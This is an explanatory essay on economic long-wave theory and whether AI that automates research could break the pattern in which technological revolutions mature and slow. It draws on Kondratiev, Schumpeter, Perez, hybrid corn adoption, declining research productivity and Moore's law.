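# Whether AI that automates invention breaks the long-wave pattern of technological revolutions

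## What long waves are and why each is expected to end

A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a proposed economic cycle of about 40 to 60 years, with a faster-growing half and a slower-growing half. It is named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who described the pattern in the 1920s. Most later versions of the theory attach each wave to a technological revolution, a cluster of linked new technologies, industries and infrastructure (steam engines, coal mines and railways, for instance) that transforms the whole economy. Such a revolution takes decades to spread. After about half a century its markets are full, its technologies offer few further gains, and growth slows until another revolution takes over.

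Artificial intelligence (AI) challenges the last part of this account. A technology that does research could in principle find its own improvements and new uses, so growth could continue, or even speed up, when long-wave theorists expect it to slow. How much of the theory this would contradict depends on the version, because its supporters make different claims. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), who support the theory, acknowledge in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that most economists do not accept it in any form.

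### Kondratiev's series and Schumpeter's innovations

Kondratiev worked with 25 statistical series running from 1780 to the 1920s, mostly for England, France and the United States. They covered wholesale prices, wages, interest rates, foreign trade and the output of coal, iron and lead. In *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, Hecht (2023) reconstructs his method. Kondratiev fitted a smooth trend curve to a series, subtracted the trend, and averaged what remained over nine years at a time. This cancelled out ordinary business cycles of seven to eleven years and left slower rises and falls. He dated the first upswing from about 1790 to 1810–17 and the first downswing from then to 1844–51. The second upswing lasted until 1870–75 and the second downswing until 1890–96. The third upswing ended between 1914 and 1920. During downswings, output usually grew more slowly but seldom fell.

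According to Day, in *The Theory of Long Waves*, Kondratiev used the two completed cycles to argue that the crisis of 1920–21 was capitalism regaining its balance, while many Bolsheviks saw it as the start of capitalism's collapse. The Soviet state imprisoned him in 1930 and executed him in 1938, although Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, attributes this more to his support for agriculture and markets in economic planning than to the theory.

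Kondratiev looked for the cause mainly in investment in long-lived capital, but he also noticed that many important inventions date from the downswings and come into large-scale use only when the next upswing begins. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made that observation central to the theory in *Business Cycles* (1939). He argued that an entrepreneur who brings a radical innovation to market attracts many imitators and improvers, and their combined investment lifts the economy; the more important the innovations, the longer the cycle. He tied the wave of 1787–1842 to the Industrial Revolution in England and the wave of 1843–1897 to the railways, and dated the start of a third to 1898. Simon Kuznets, an economist who also thought technology central to growth, objected in a review within a year that Schumpeter had shown neither that 50-year cycles existed nor that great innovations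 clustered in time. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, trace much of the later statistical dispute to that review.

Innovation is only one of the proposed causes. Goldstein (1988), in *Knowledge Cumulation in the Long Cycle Field*, sorts the field into three schools, which explain long waves by innovation, by capital investment, and by recurrent crises of capitalism centred on class struggle. The investment school's best-known model, by the engineer Jay Forrester and his group, produces waves without any new technology. Companies that make capital goods also need them, so when demand rises they order from one another, which raises demand further until the sector overbuilds and stalls. Only the innovation school attributes the slowdown to inventions running out. If waves come from overbuilding instead, AI that automates invention has no obvious bearing on them,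 and data centres can be overbuilt too.

### Perez's five revolutions

Carlota Perez, who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, has the most developed innovation account. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, describes how single technologies join into technology systems, as television drew in set makers, broadcasters, advertisers and repair shops. Several systems that share skills, suppliers and customers make up a technological revolution. A techno-economic paradigm, her term for a shared idea of the best way to organise production and business, spreads with the revolution and carries the gains into old industries too. Examples are the assembly line and the hierarchical corporation in the age of the car, and networks of flexible firms in the age of the computer.

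Perez counts five revolutions since the 1770s, each with a symbolic opening event, a cheap input and a new infrastructure. The table's last column gives the turning points from Perez and Murray Leach.

| Revolution | Opening event | Cheap input | Main infrastructure | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill at Cromford | Water power | Canals | 1797–1801 |
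| Steam and railways | 1829, trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | Coal | National railways | 1848–50 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways | 1890–95 |
| Oil, the car and mass production | 1908, first Ford Model T | Oil | Roads, electricity networks | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | Microprocessors | Internet | 2000–03, then 2008 onwards |

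The turning point separates a wave's two halves, installation and deployment. During installation, financiers back the new industries, old skills and regions lose out, and speculation ends in a crash. During deployment, producers and governments take the lead and the technologies spread through the whole economy. The age of the car shows the sequence most clearly. Cars, radio and housing boomed in the 1920s, the crash of 1929 and the Depression followed, and then the long post-war expansion filled suburbs with cars and refrigerators. Perez and Murray Leach argue that deployment depends on political forces strong enough to produce regulation and welfare policies that suit the new technologies. In early 2022 they still placed the world at the turning point of the fifth revolution, with deployment ahead, and they counted AI among that revolution's technologies.

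### Why a revolution matures

Perez starts from the life of a single product. Its first version is crude, and improvement is slow while designers and users work out what it should be. Once they settle on a dominant design, improvements come fast. Later they slow again, because each gain takes more effort than the one before. She takes the idea of this final slowdown from the German economist Julius Wolf, who in 1912 described diminishing returns to investment in innovation. Plotted over time, the product's improvement follows an S-curve.

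A technology system follows the same life cycle on a larger scale, with new products in place of improvements. In Perez's example, electrical appliances for the twentieth-century home began with refrigerators and washing machines and ended with electric can-openers and carving knives. Late products also have shorter lives, since makers and buyers have learnt what to do with them. Air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of new American cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took under eight. Quick adoption shortens the period in which a producer's sales can grow.

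Saturated markets slow growth. Sales of washing machines to new owners can be at their peak when half of households own one, but once nearly all do, most sales are replacements. Silverberg notes more generally that a technology adds most to growth when it is halfway through its spread, so its contribution starts to shrink long before its use stops rising.

The role of the cheap input in ending a revolution is less certain. Perez does not argue that coal, steel or oil ran short and ended their revolutions; one of her conditions for a key input is that it should be "inexhaustible in the foreseeable future". Another is that it should be cheap and getting cheaper. A falling price keeps encouraging designers to find new uses for the input, so her account implies that this incentive disappears if the price stops falling, even when the input is still plentiful.

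Mature industries eventually can no longer reinvest their profits on good terms in their own fields, so investors move the idle capital to untried ones, where it finances the installation of the next technological revolution. Gerhard Mensch, an economist of the innovation school, described the same shift within firms, where managers neglect radical innovations while the old products sell well and take them up when falling profits leave no alternative. Perez describes how a society can adapt its regulations, training and common sense so well to one paradigm that they delay the next.

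None of these steps explains why the process should last about fifty years, and there is no accepted explanation, though some of the delays can be measured. Perez estimates that public institutions have typically lagged 20 to 30 years behind firms in adopting a new paradigm. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert also found a lag of 20 to 30 years between innovation and its effect on productivity. Studies of transport and energy systems found that a new infrastructure takes around 50 years to spread, and that successive systems are spaced surprisingly regularly. Silverberg knew of no reason for this regularity. These are delays in building, buying and reorganising, which faster invention would not by itself remove.

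### Cycles in output and surges of diffusion

The term "long waves" covers two different claims. Kondratiev's followers claim that growth in output, prices or trade rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Their evidence is statistical, and a long enough data series without that rhythm would refute the claim. Perez abandoned this claim and writes instead of great surges of development, meaning the spread of one technological revolution after another through the economy and society. She explicitly presents this as a break with Kondratiev and Schumpeter. Growth figures may reflect a surge, but she does not define it by them. Perez and Murray Leach hold that totals such as gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of a country or the world, hide more than they reveal.

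Scholars of Kondratiev's cycles usually put a peak between 1968 and 1974, followed by a downswing until 1984–91, an upswing until 2007–08 and a downswing since. Perez, by contrast, dates a new revolution from the microprocessor in 1971, just as the first of these downswings begins, because she counts from when the technologies first appear, while they are still confined to a small part of the economy.

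Her surges have no fixed length either. The opening dates in the table are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The gaps average 50 years, which helps explain why people often quote half a century, but the longest is nearly twice the shortest. In 2026 the fifth revolution was 55 years old, still eight years short of the fourth's length.

### Whether the waves exist

Nobody seriously doubts that growth has varied over decades. *Technological innovation and long waves* (Rosenberg, 2009) describes the dispute as being over whether these variations are more than a sum of random events.

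The best evidence for a cycle in world output comes from Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*. Spectral analysis splits a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation belongs to each. Korotayev and Tsirel applied it to yearly growth in world GDP from 1871 to 2007 and found a wave of 52 to 53 years, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation and was statistically indistinguishable from noise. They suspected that two world wars and the Depression were obscuring the wave, so they replaced every value from 1914 to 1946 with an average and ran the analysis again. The long wave then stood out, and together with a 17-year wave that fits into it three times, it accounted for about 20% of the variation. A pattern this strong would arise by chance 4 to 5% of the time, which just passes the usual test for statistical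 significance.

That support is thin, because the replaced years make up 33 of the 137 in the series and include most of what should be the third wave's downswing. The wave therefore appears after much of the evidence that doesn't fit it has been removed. The remaining years cover fewer than three full cycles. The wave is also small, moving growth about half a percentage point above or below an average of about 3%. It was of limited use for forecasting too, since Korotayev and Tsirel could not decide whether the 2008–09 crisis had begun a downswing or only interrupted an upswing that would peak in 2018–2020. By 2020 Korotayev and colleagues had opted for the downswing.

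Hecht re-estimates 16 of Kondratiev's own series with modern methods. Depending on the method, the average wave lasts 45 to 49 years, close to what Kondratiev reported. Estimates for single series vary more, with one technique giving 39 years for English cast iron and 61 for French prices. Hecht's models also assume a long cycle, so they are better suited to measuring its length than to testing whether it exists. The data stop in the 1920s, and the pattern later disappeared from prices, where it had once been clearest, after the Second World War.

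Silverberg criticizes the methods used to find long waves. Because output grows, an analyst has to remove the trend before looking for cycles, and without a good reason to prefer one trend curve over another, the choice can produce almost any long cycle. Smoothing can be just as misleading. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev in Moscow, proved that moving averages of purely random numbers can rise and fall like a business cycle. These problems also affect recent work. Korotayev and colleagues report that in rich countries since 1960 the waves are hardly visible beneath a steady decline in growth, but become clear after one subtracts the trend and takes a nine-year moving average, as Kondratiev did.

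Researchers who avoid these traps find little evidence of long waves. Economic series typically contain fluctuations of every length, with the slow ones largest and no special peak at 50 years. Silverberg suspects that a longer record would reveal longer waves. He and Bart Verspagen also compared lists of major innovations with a model of random arrivals. The innovations clustered more than chance would produce, but the clusters did not come at regular intervals or trigger one another.

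Yet Silverberg judges Schumpeter's model of innovation, imitation and investment to be basically correct. In simulations that Silverberg built with Lehnert, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, and companies must build new equipment to use them. The simulated economy still goes through swings of 40 to 60 years, though they are never strictly periodic. Silverberg shows from *Business Cycles* that Schumpeter denied his theory required a constant period, but then wonders what evidence could have counted against the theory.

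If AI prevented even one downswing, it would break a strict 52-year cycle. An irregular succession of surges is harder to break because it sets no date for the slowdown. On balance, this evidence favors testing only the irregular version, by checking whether the technology matures at all, however late.

### Three curves that begin alike

Suppose three economies each start at a level of 1 and grow at first by 2% a year.

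In the first the rate never changes. This is exponential growth, and the economy doubles every 35 years.

The second follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling at three times the starting level. Its formula is 3/(1 + 2e^(−0.03t)), where t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. Its annual growth rate is 3% times the unfilled share of the ceiling. That share starts at two-thirds and shrinks every year, so growth starts at 2% and slows. The amount added each year still rises until year 23, when the economy reaches half its ceiling.

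The third follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.02t). Its growth rate is 2% multiplied by the level reached, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that 6.25. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 50 years, and the formula gives infinity in year 50. No real economy can become infinite, so growth must depart from the formula before then.

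| Year | Exponential: level (growth rate) | S-curve: level (growth rate) | Hyperbola: level (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| 10 | 1.22 (2%) | 1.21 (1.8%) | 1.25 (2.5%) |
| 25 | 1.65 (2%) | 1.54 (1.5%) | 2.00 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.23 (2%) | 1.87 (1.1%) | 5.00 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.66 (2%) | 2.06 (0.9%) | 50.00 (100%) |

After ten years the highest and lowest levels are less than 4% apart, a gap that one recession could hide. By year 40 the difference is unmistakable. Finding out early which curve an economy is on requires looking at the causes of growth, because the totals are still too close together.

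In these terms, the long-wave picture is a series of S-curves stacked on one another. Each revolution slows as it nears its ceiling, and if the next takes off soon enough, the total fluctuates around a roughly exponential path. The picture does not include hyperbolic growth, although some authors have fitted a hyperbola to the distant past of the world economy.

### What AI could change

The case that AI is different rests on its generality, the speed at which it improves and its use in research.

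Generality alone is not enough reason to expect AI to break the long-wave pattern. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries use it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Perez's revolutions are full of such technologies, including steam and electricity, which matured even though they spread nearly everywhere. A broad technology has more markets to fill, which postpones saturation. Rapid improvement also has a precedent in the microprocessor, and it may even bring maturity forward if the technology's possibilities run out sooner.

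AI's use in research is the stronger argument because it bears on the first cause of maturity, which is that improvements along a technical path become harder to find. If AI makes research cheaper and better as it advances, research effort may grow as fast as the difficulty, or faster. AI might also open new paths before the old ones close, in which case investors would have no reason to move their capital elsewhere. This argument applies less to the other causes. An invention can create a market, but people still have to want the product, afford it and find room for it. Chips and electricity have to keep getting cheaper. Institutions that took 20 to 30 years to adapt to earlier revolutions would have to adapt to this one.

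A boom would prove little about whether AI breaks the long-wave pattern, because both versions of the theory allow for faster growth at about this time, with or without AI. Perez and Murray Leach expect the deployment of the fifth revolution to come next, if politics allows it. On the Kondratiev dating, earlier downswings lasted roughly 17 to 34 years, so the one that began in 2007–08 would end between the mid-2020s and the early 2040s. The cases therefore have to be judged by what happens to the slowdown that the theory predicts after the boom.

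The long-wave pattern continues if AI reaches limits, as earlier technologies did. In that case, improving AI becomes more expensive, its markets fill, growth slows, and another cluster of technologies takes over after an interval within the range of past ones. A larger boom than usual would still fit the pattern, provided that it fades.

The waves shorten if revolutions still mature but follow each other much faster. A modest reduction would not be new, since Perez's shortest gap is 33 years and some researchers thought, before the recent progress in AI, that Kondratiev's cycles had shrunk to about 45 years. Gaps of ten or fifteen years would be new, and they would require buyers, builders and governments to speed up along with the laboratories.

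A wave never matures if its growth never slows. In the weaker form of this scenario, AI research offsets the rising difficulty of invention and the growth rate holds steady, as on an exponential curve. In the stronger form, the growth rate keeps rising, as on a hyperbola, until some limit stops it. A series of ever-shorter waves would look much like a hyperbola from a distance, since each doubling on a hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, but each wave, however brief, would still include a slowdown.

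## Research laboratories, hybrid corn and computer chips

People had ways to speed up invention before AI. Companies have run research laboratories for about 150 years, plant breeders found a systematic way to produce better corn, and engineers use computers to design the next computers. Each is a method of inventing, a technique that yields many inventions instead of one. If such a method were enough to stop a technological revolution from maturing, one of these should have done so by now. None clearly has, and whether AI can do so depends largely on what limited the others.

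### The industrial laboratory

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". He meant the organised work of turning a scientific idea into a usable product, which he thought required trained people to solve one design problem after another. He credited German universities and technical schools with making this work a profession, so that progress depended less on rare talent and luck.

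Companies soon brought the method in-house. German dye manufacturers hired university chemists to search for new colours, Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, and General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900. All this happened during Perez's age of steel, electricity and heavy engineering, so research laboratories could have prolonged that revolution and every later one. The next two revolutions came after the shortest and longest intervals in her list, so the laboratories had no consistent effect on the spacing.

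In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that teams of specialists were turning innovation into routine work and leaving less for the individual entrepreneur to do, which he expected to change capitalism. If he was right, innovations should arrive more evenly and the long waves should flatten, but his argument doesn't imply that growth would speed up.

Jones (2026) reports in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply average income nearly twentyfold. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all spread during that time without a lasting change in the rate. This record counts against the view that a method of inventing must make growth accelerate. It does not strongly support long-wave theory either, because growth this steady leaves room only for shallow waves, like the one that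 Korotayev and Tsirel found in world output.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is a narrower case that is easier to follow from beginning to end. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) called it "an invention of a method of inventing" and measured how it spread across the United States.

To produce hybrid corn, a breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and keeps only the best. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses yield far more than ordinary corn. The botanist George Shull proposed this method in 1908. The seed was too expensive to sell because it had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents. In 1918 Donald Jones, a breeder at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved the problem by crossing two crosses with each other, so that the commercial seed grew on vigorous plants.

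The double cross was a breeding method, so farmers could not plant it directly. Breeders had to search for suitable hybrids in each region, partly because a hybrid suited to one length of growing season often fails in another. Evenson and Kislev (2005) emphasise this step between the method and its usable products, and find it again in the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding crop varieties to poorer countries.

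Griliches fitted an S-curve to each state's adoption of hybrid seed. His formula is P = K/(1 + e^(−(a + bt))), where P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption and a shifts the curve earlier or later. He took the year a state reached 10% of its ceiling as the date when good hybrids became commercially available there.

| State | 10% of ceiling reached | Speed (b) | Time from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
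|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | about 1936 | 1.02 | about 4 years | 100% of corn acreage |
| Alabama | about 1948 | 0.51 | about 8 years | 80% of corn acreage |

In Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Alabama started later because southern breeders had few good hybrids to offer before the mid-1940s, not only because farmers were cautious. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. In one Iowa district, the number of producers entering their seed in the official yield test rose from five in 1935 to fifty in 1941, a small-scale example of the crowd of imitators Schumpeter described.

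The use of hybrid seed saturated quickly, as long-wave theory would predict, but seed sales and research continued after the market was full. Hybrid plants do not pass on their full vigour to their offspring, so farmers have to buy new seed every year, unlike a household that already owns a washing machine. Breeders also kept replacing old hybrids with better ones. Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that better hybrids could even raise the ceiling on adoption in regions where the existing ones were not profitable. In this case at least, a method of inventing continued to produce improvements long after nearly everyone had adopted its products.

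### Machine learning as a method of inventing

Hybridisation helped crop breeders and hardly anyone else. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) asked which kinds of AI might help research in general as the double cross helped corn breeding. They classified technologies by whether each is general-purpose and whether each is a method of inventing.

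| | Limited to certain fields | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of inventing** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| **A method of inventing** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large collections of data. "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation" gives the example of Atomwise, a company that used such networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, although no drug found this way had reached the market when the paper was written. The paper argues that such a tool both cuts the cost of existing research and changes which problems researchers can attempt. Lenses had a similar effect, since they were useful in spectacles but also opened whole fields of science through microscopes and telescopes.

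By this argument, AI is not the first invention of its kind, though there have been few others. For studying long waves, digital computing is a better comparison than lenses, since the microscope and the telescope are older than the Industrial Revolution. Cockburn and colleagues name computing as an earlier research tool with very wide uses. It is also the core of Perez's fifth revolution, and its use in research did not stop it from fitting her pattern.

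AI now covers more of the research process than it did in 2019. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews work in which scientists use AI to generate hypotheses and design experiments as well as to make predictions. It also introduces a mathematical model of what companies would do with such a tool. Each company in the model innovates by combining existing ideas and chooses how far apart those ideas should be. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed.

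AI makes distant combinations easier, so companies at first take more risks. But it also helps their competitors replace each successful product sooner, which leaves a company less time to earn back the cost of a risky project. Under certain conditions, companies return to small improvements once AI does more than a certain share of the research tasks. Total knowledge can still grow faster, because innovations arrive more often, but in some of the simulations its growth eventually slows.

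The model has not been tested against data, so it establishes only a possibility. That possibility matters for long waves because small improvements use up the potential of an existing revolution, while a new one presumably has to start from something more radical. If cheaper research went mostly into small improvements, AI could make the existing revolution mature sooner.

### More researchers for the same growth

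Corn yields kept rising after hybrids had conquered the Corn Belt, but breeders had to work much harder for each gain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found the same in almost every field they examined. Their starting point is a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is growth divided by this effort. For the whole American economy, they use the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that additional labour and equipment cannot explain. If research productivity were constant, 20 times as many researchers would produce a growth rate 20 times as high.

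| Field | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |

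The crop figures count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines in research productivity are smaller, and research productivity for cotton rises slightly. For corn, it still falls 12-fold on this broader measure, and both measures imply that corn yields in 2009 were growing at less than half their 1969 rate. Corn, the crop for which breeders had their celebrated method, showed the steepest decline of the four by this period.

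In the whole economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the increase in research effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two. The fall averaged 5.1% a year, and at that pace a country has to double its research effort about every 14 years to keep growth steady.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as in individual fields. They use the economy-wide figure, which includes all the new fields, to answer an objection close to long-wave theory. The objection is that each field may run out of easy improvements while research as a whole stays as productive as ever, because new fields keep replacing old ones, first steam, then electricity, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing.

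The crop and chip figures support Perez's account of how a single revolution matures, but the evidence fits her account of renewal less well. If each revolution fully restored the supply of easy improvements, research productivity should recover when a new one takes hold. The economy-wide data show only one small recovery, between the 1980s and the 1990s, which fits the computer boom. It interrupted an eightfold fall from the 1960s to the 2000s. Eight decades of data are far too few to detect a 50-year cycle. Still, successive revolutions seem to have sustained growth only because each had many more researchers than the last.

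Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the American companies that Bloom and colleagues studied. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), which applied the same method to companies in China and Germany and also found a decline.

### Whether ideas are harder to find

Much of the criticism concerns how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity. According to the OECD, they ask whether constant effort produces constant percentage growth, and critics doubt that this is the right question. Suppose breeders add two bushels an acre every year. When yields have risen from 80 to 160 bushels, annual growth has halved from 2.5% to 1.25%, and the breeders count as half as productive, although they add as many bushels as before. Bloom and colleagues accept the point to some extent, and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might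 have been a more accurate title. Percentage growth is a poor guide to whether scientists are running out of ideas, but it is the right measure for long waves, because the theory is about growth rates.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's research effort, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and also wears out. The delay alone doesn't change how fast research productivity falls if effort grows at a steady rate. With a ten-year delay, for example, the correct figure for effort is smaller by the same proportion in every year, so measured productivity is higher by a constant proportion throughout.

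The wearing out of knowledge, which Alston and Pardey also stress, seems the more serious problem. When a new pest attacks a resistant variety, breeders need new research just to maintain yields. This work is useful, but it adds no growth that Bloom and colleagues could count. If maintenance takes up more and more of the research budget, less is left for raising yields, which is another way for a technology to mature.

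The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to census records of all American private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021, so they could examine the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth. Like Bloom and colleagues, they find that research spending rose (threefold since 1977) while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, but they disagree about the cause.

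Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among companies listed on the stock market, which may be why earlier researchers saw a decline. A company that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by 2016. Companies whose patents increased faster also grew faster, and that link did not weaken. But the growth that patents did not account for fell, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, though one possibility they raise is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas.

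Patents are an imperfect measure because they cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more and may have become scarcer. Their data also begin six years after the microprocessor, from which Perez dates the current revolution, so they cover only this revolution and cannot show whether research was easier in earlier ones. The data do weaken the claim that this revolution has been running out of inventions.

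If they are right, automated research might remove the wrong obstacle to growth. Bloom's account implies that growth needs many artificial researchers, but Fort's implies that it may not. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, makes this argument. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes the same argument and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Neither piece is about long waves, but both leave more room for Perez's other causes of maturity, such as saturated markets and institutions that suit an older economy.

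### Computers that design computers

Chips are the closest precedent for AI that improves itself, because better chips allow better tools for designing chips. In the early 1970s engineers drew the layout of a processor largely by hand. Nobody could draw a modern processor that way, so engineers now describe what a chip should do in a programming language, and software turns the description into circuits, arranges and connects them, and simulates the result.

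Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. The count has doubled about every two years for half a century, which corresponds to growth of about 35% a year. This pattern is called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders.

Research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chip density did not grow any faster. This estimate covers 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Bloom and colleagues get increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research they count. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

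Moore's law is evidence both for and against the long-wave pattern. An S-curve with no obvious ceiling after 50 years is unusual, and it has let the cheap input of the fifth revolution, computer chips, keep getting cheaper for as long as a whole wave normally lasts. But the industry postponed the slowdown by spending more, as one would expect with a maturing technology.

Computers' share of the economy also stayed surprisingly small as computing became cheap. Jones charts information technology's share of American value added from 1985 to 2025, and it stays between 3% and 4.5%. Computers spread everywhere, but he finds that rapidly falling prices outweighed the growth in their use, so their share of income shrank. He attributes their modest effect on total output to the fact that they speed up some tasks and leave others as slow as before.

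AI is now taking over some of the design work that earlier software left to engineers. Google has used it since about 2020 to arrange components on the processors that run its AI, although other chip researchers have disputed how much better these layouts are. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that its system AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming processor. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the changes that work. This created a feedback loop in which AI improved the hardware it runs on. But the improvement was small, because engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and people still have to build the factories that make the chips.

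### Who does the research

A defender of the long-wave pattern can argue from this history that new methods of inventing, some of them very general, have appeared before, and American growth stayed near 2% a year. Jones describes a pessimistic possibility that fits this argument well, in which the great inventions of the past kept growth from slowing and AI is the latest of them, sustaining 2% growth for another few decades. He is writing about growth in general, but long-wave theorists would recognise the idea that each revolution arrives in time to replace one that is fading.

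This case has a weakness: people did the research in all of these examples. Better corn did not produce more corn breeders, and although a successful laboratory could pay for more scientists, each needed about two decades of education and was then unavailable for other work. American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the population grew about two and a half times. Most of the increase must therefore have come from devoting a larger share of the country's skilled work to research, and that share cannot rise forever.

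AI could remove this limit if it could do the whole job, because a company can run as many copies of a program as its chips and electricity allow. The results of research could then expand research itself, which was never possible before. Jones therefore considers faster growth "distinctly possible" despite 150 years of steadiness, although he expects it to come slowly. The record of 2% growth is good evidence about tools that assist researchers but much weaker evidence about a tool that replaces them.

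Chips show roughly how far the assisting tools fell short. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. The lowest and highest estimates for the industry give 10% and 16%. These figures already include the help from better design software, because Bloom counts any gain from cheaper computing as higher research productivity. To keep Moore's law going with a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have had to make research another 14% more productive.

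That gap is not enormous, and AI might conceivably close it. Corn is a much harder case. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while the effort to improve seed rose 23-fold in 40 of those years. Unlike a faster chip, a better hybrid doesn't speed up the search for the next one. Even if AI alone sustained progress in computing, fields like this, which make up most of the economy, could still run into diminishing returns.

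## Perez's classification of AI as part of the computer revolution

Carlota Perez places AI within the fifth technological revolution, in computers and telecommunications, which began with the microprocessor in 1971, rather than treating it as a new one. If she is right, AI may enlarge that revolution's boom but should also share its eventual slowdown. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) bases her case on the difference between a revolutionary technology, which she agrees AI almost certainly is, and a technological revolution, which requires many technologies at once.

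### Why AI does not qualify on its own

Perez starts from her 2002 book, which defines a technological revolution as a cluster of "strongly interrelated" technologies, generally with its own cheap input and infrastructure. She stresses the interrelation, meaning that the technologies have to make one another more useful. In an interview, *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she illustrates this with green technology, which she does not count as a revolution. She says that an expert in solar power is not thereby an expert in wind power, whereas expertise in chips, software, the internet and AI is mutually reinforcing.

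No single technology can meet this definition, however powerful. AI also belongs to the existing cluster, because it depends on the internet, which in turn depends on powerful microprocessors and computers. All of them mechanise mental rather than manual work. Perez therefore divides the fifth revolution into chapters. The first was microprocessors, computers and software, and the second was the internet and the globalisation it allowed. AI, robotics and networks of connected devices may now form a third.

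The classification matters to Perez because it changes what governments should do. If AI is starting a new revolution, they should stand back and let investors experiment, but if it has arrived in the middle of an old one, they should regulate it and steer it towards wider benefits.

### Plastics, electricity and Bessemer steel

Perez compares AI most closely to plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production, polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber showed the potential of petrochemistry. Manufacturers found a wide range of uses for the new materials, from textiles to construction. Plastics changed production methods, made packaging cheaper and encouraged people to throw things away. They also made many skills worthless and ruined several countries that had exported natural materials. These changes happened within the revolution of oil and the car, and did not stop it from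 levelling off in the 1970s.

Perez treats electrical engineering as one branch of the steel revolution, although electricity looked even more like a revolution of its own. From the 1870s it threatened to replace the steam engine. Factories could connect each machine directly to the network, trams allowed cities to spread, and electric power and strong steel cables made skyscrapers possible. Perez classifies it with steel because neither electrical equipment nor long-distance cables could have existed without cheap steel.

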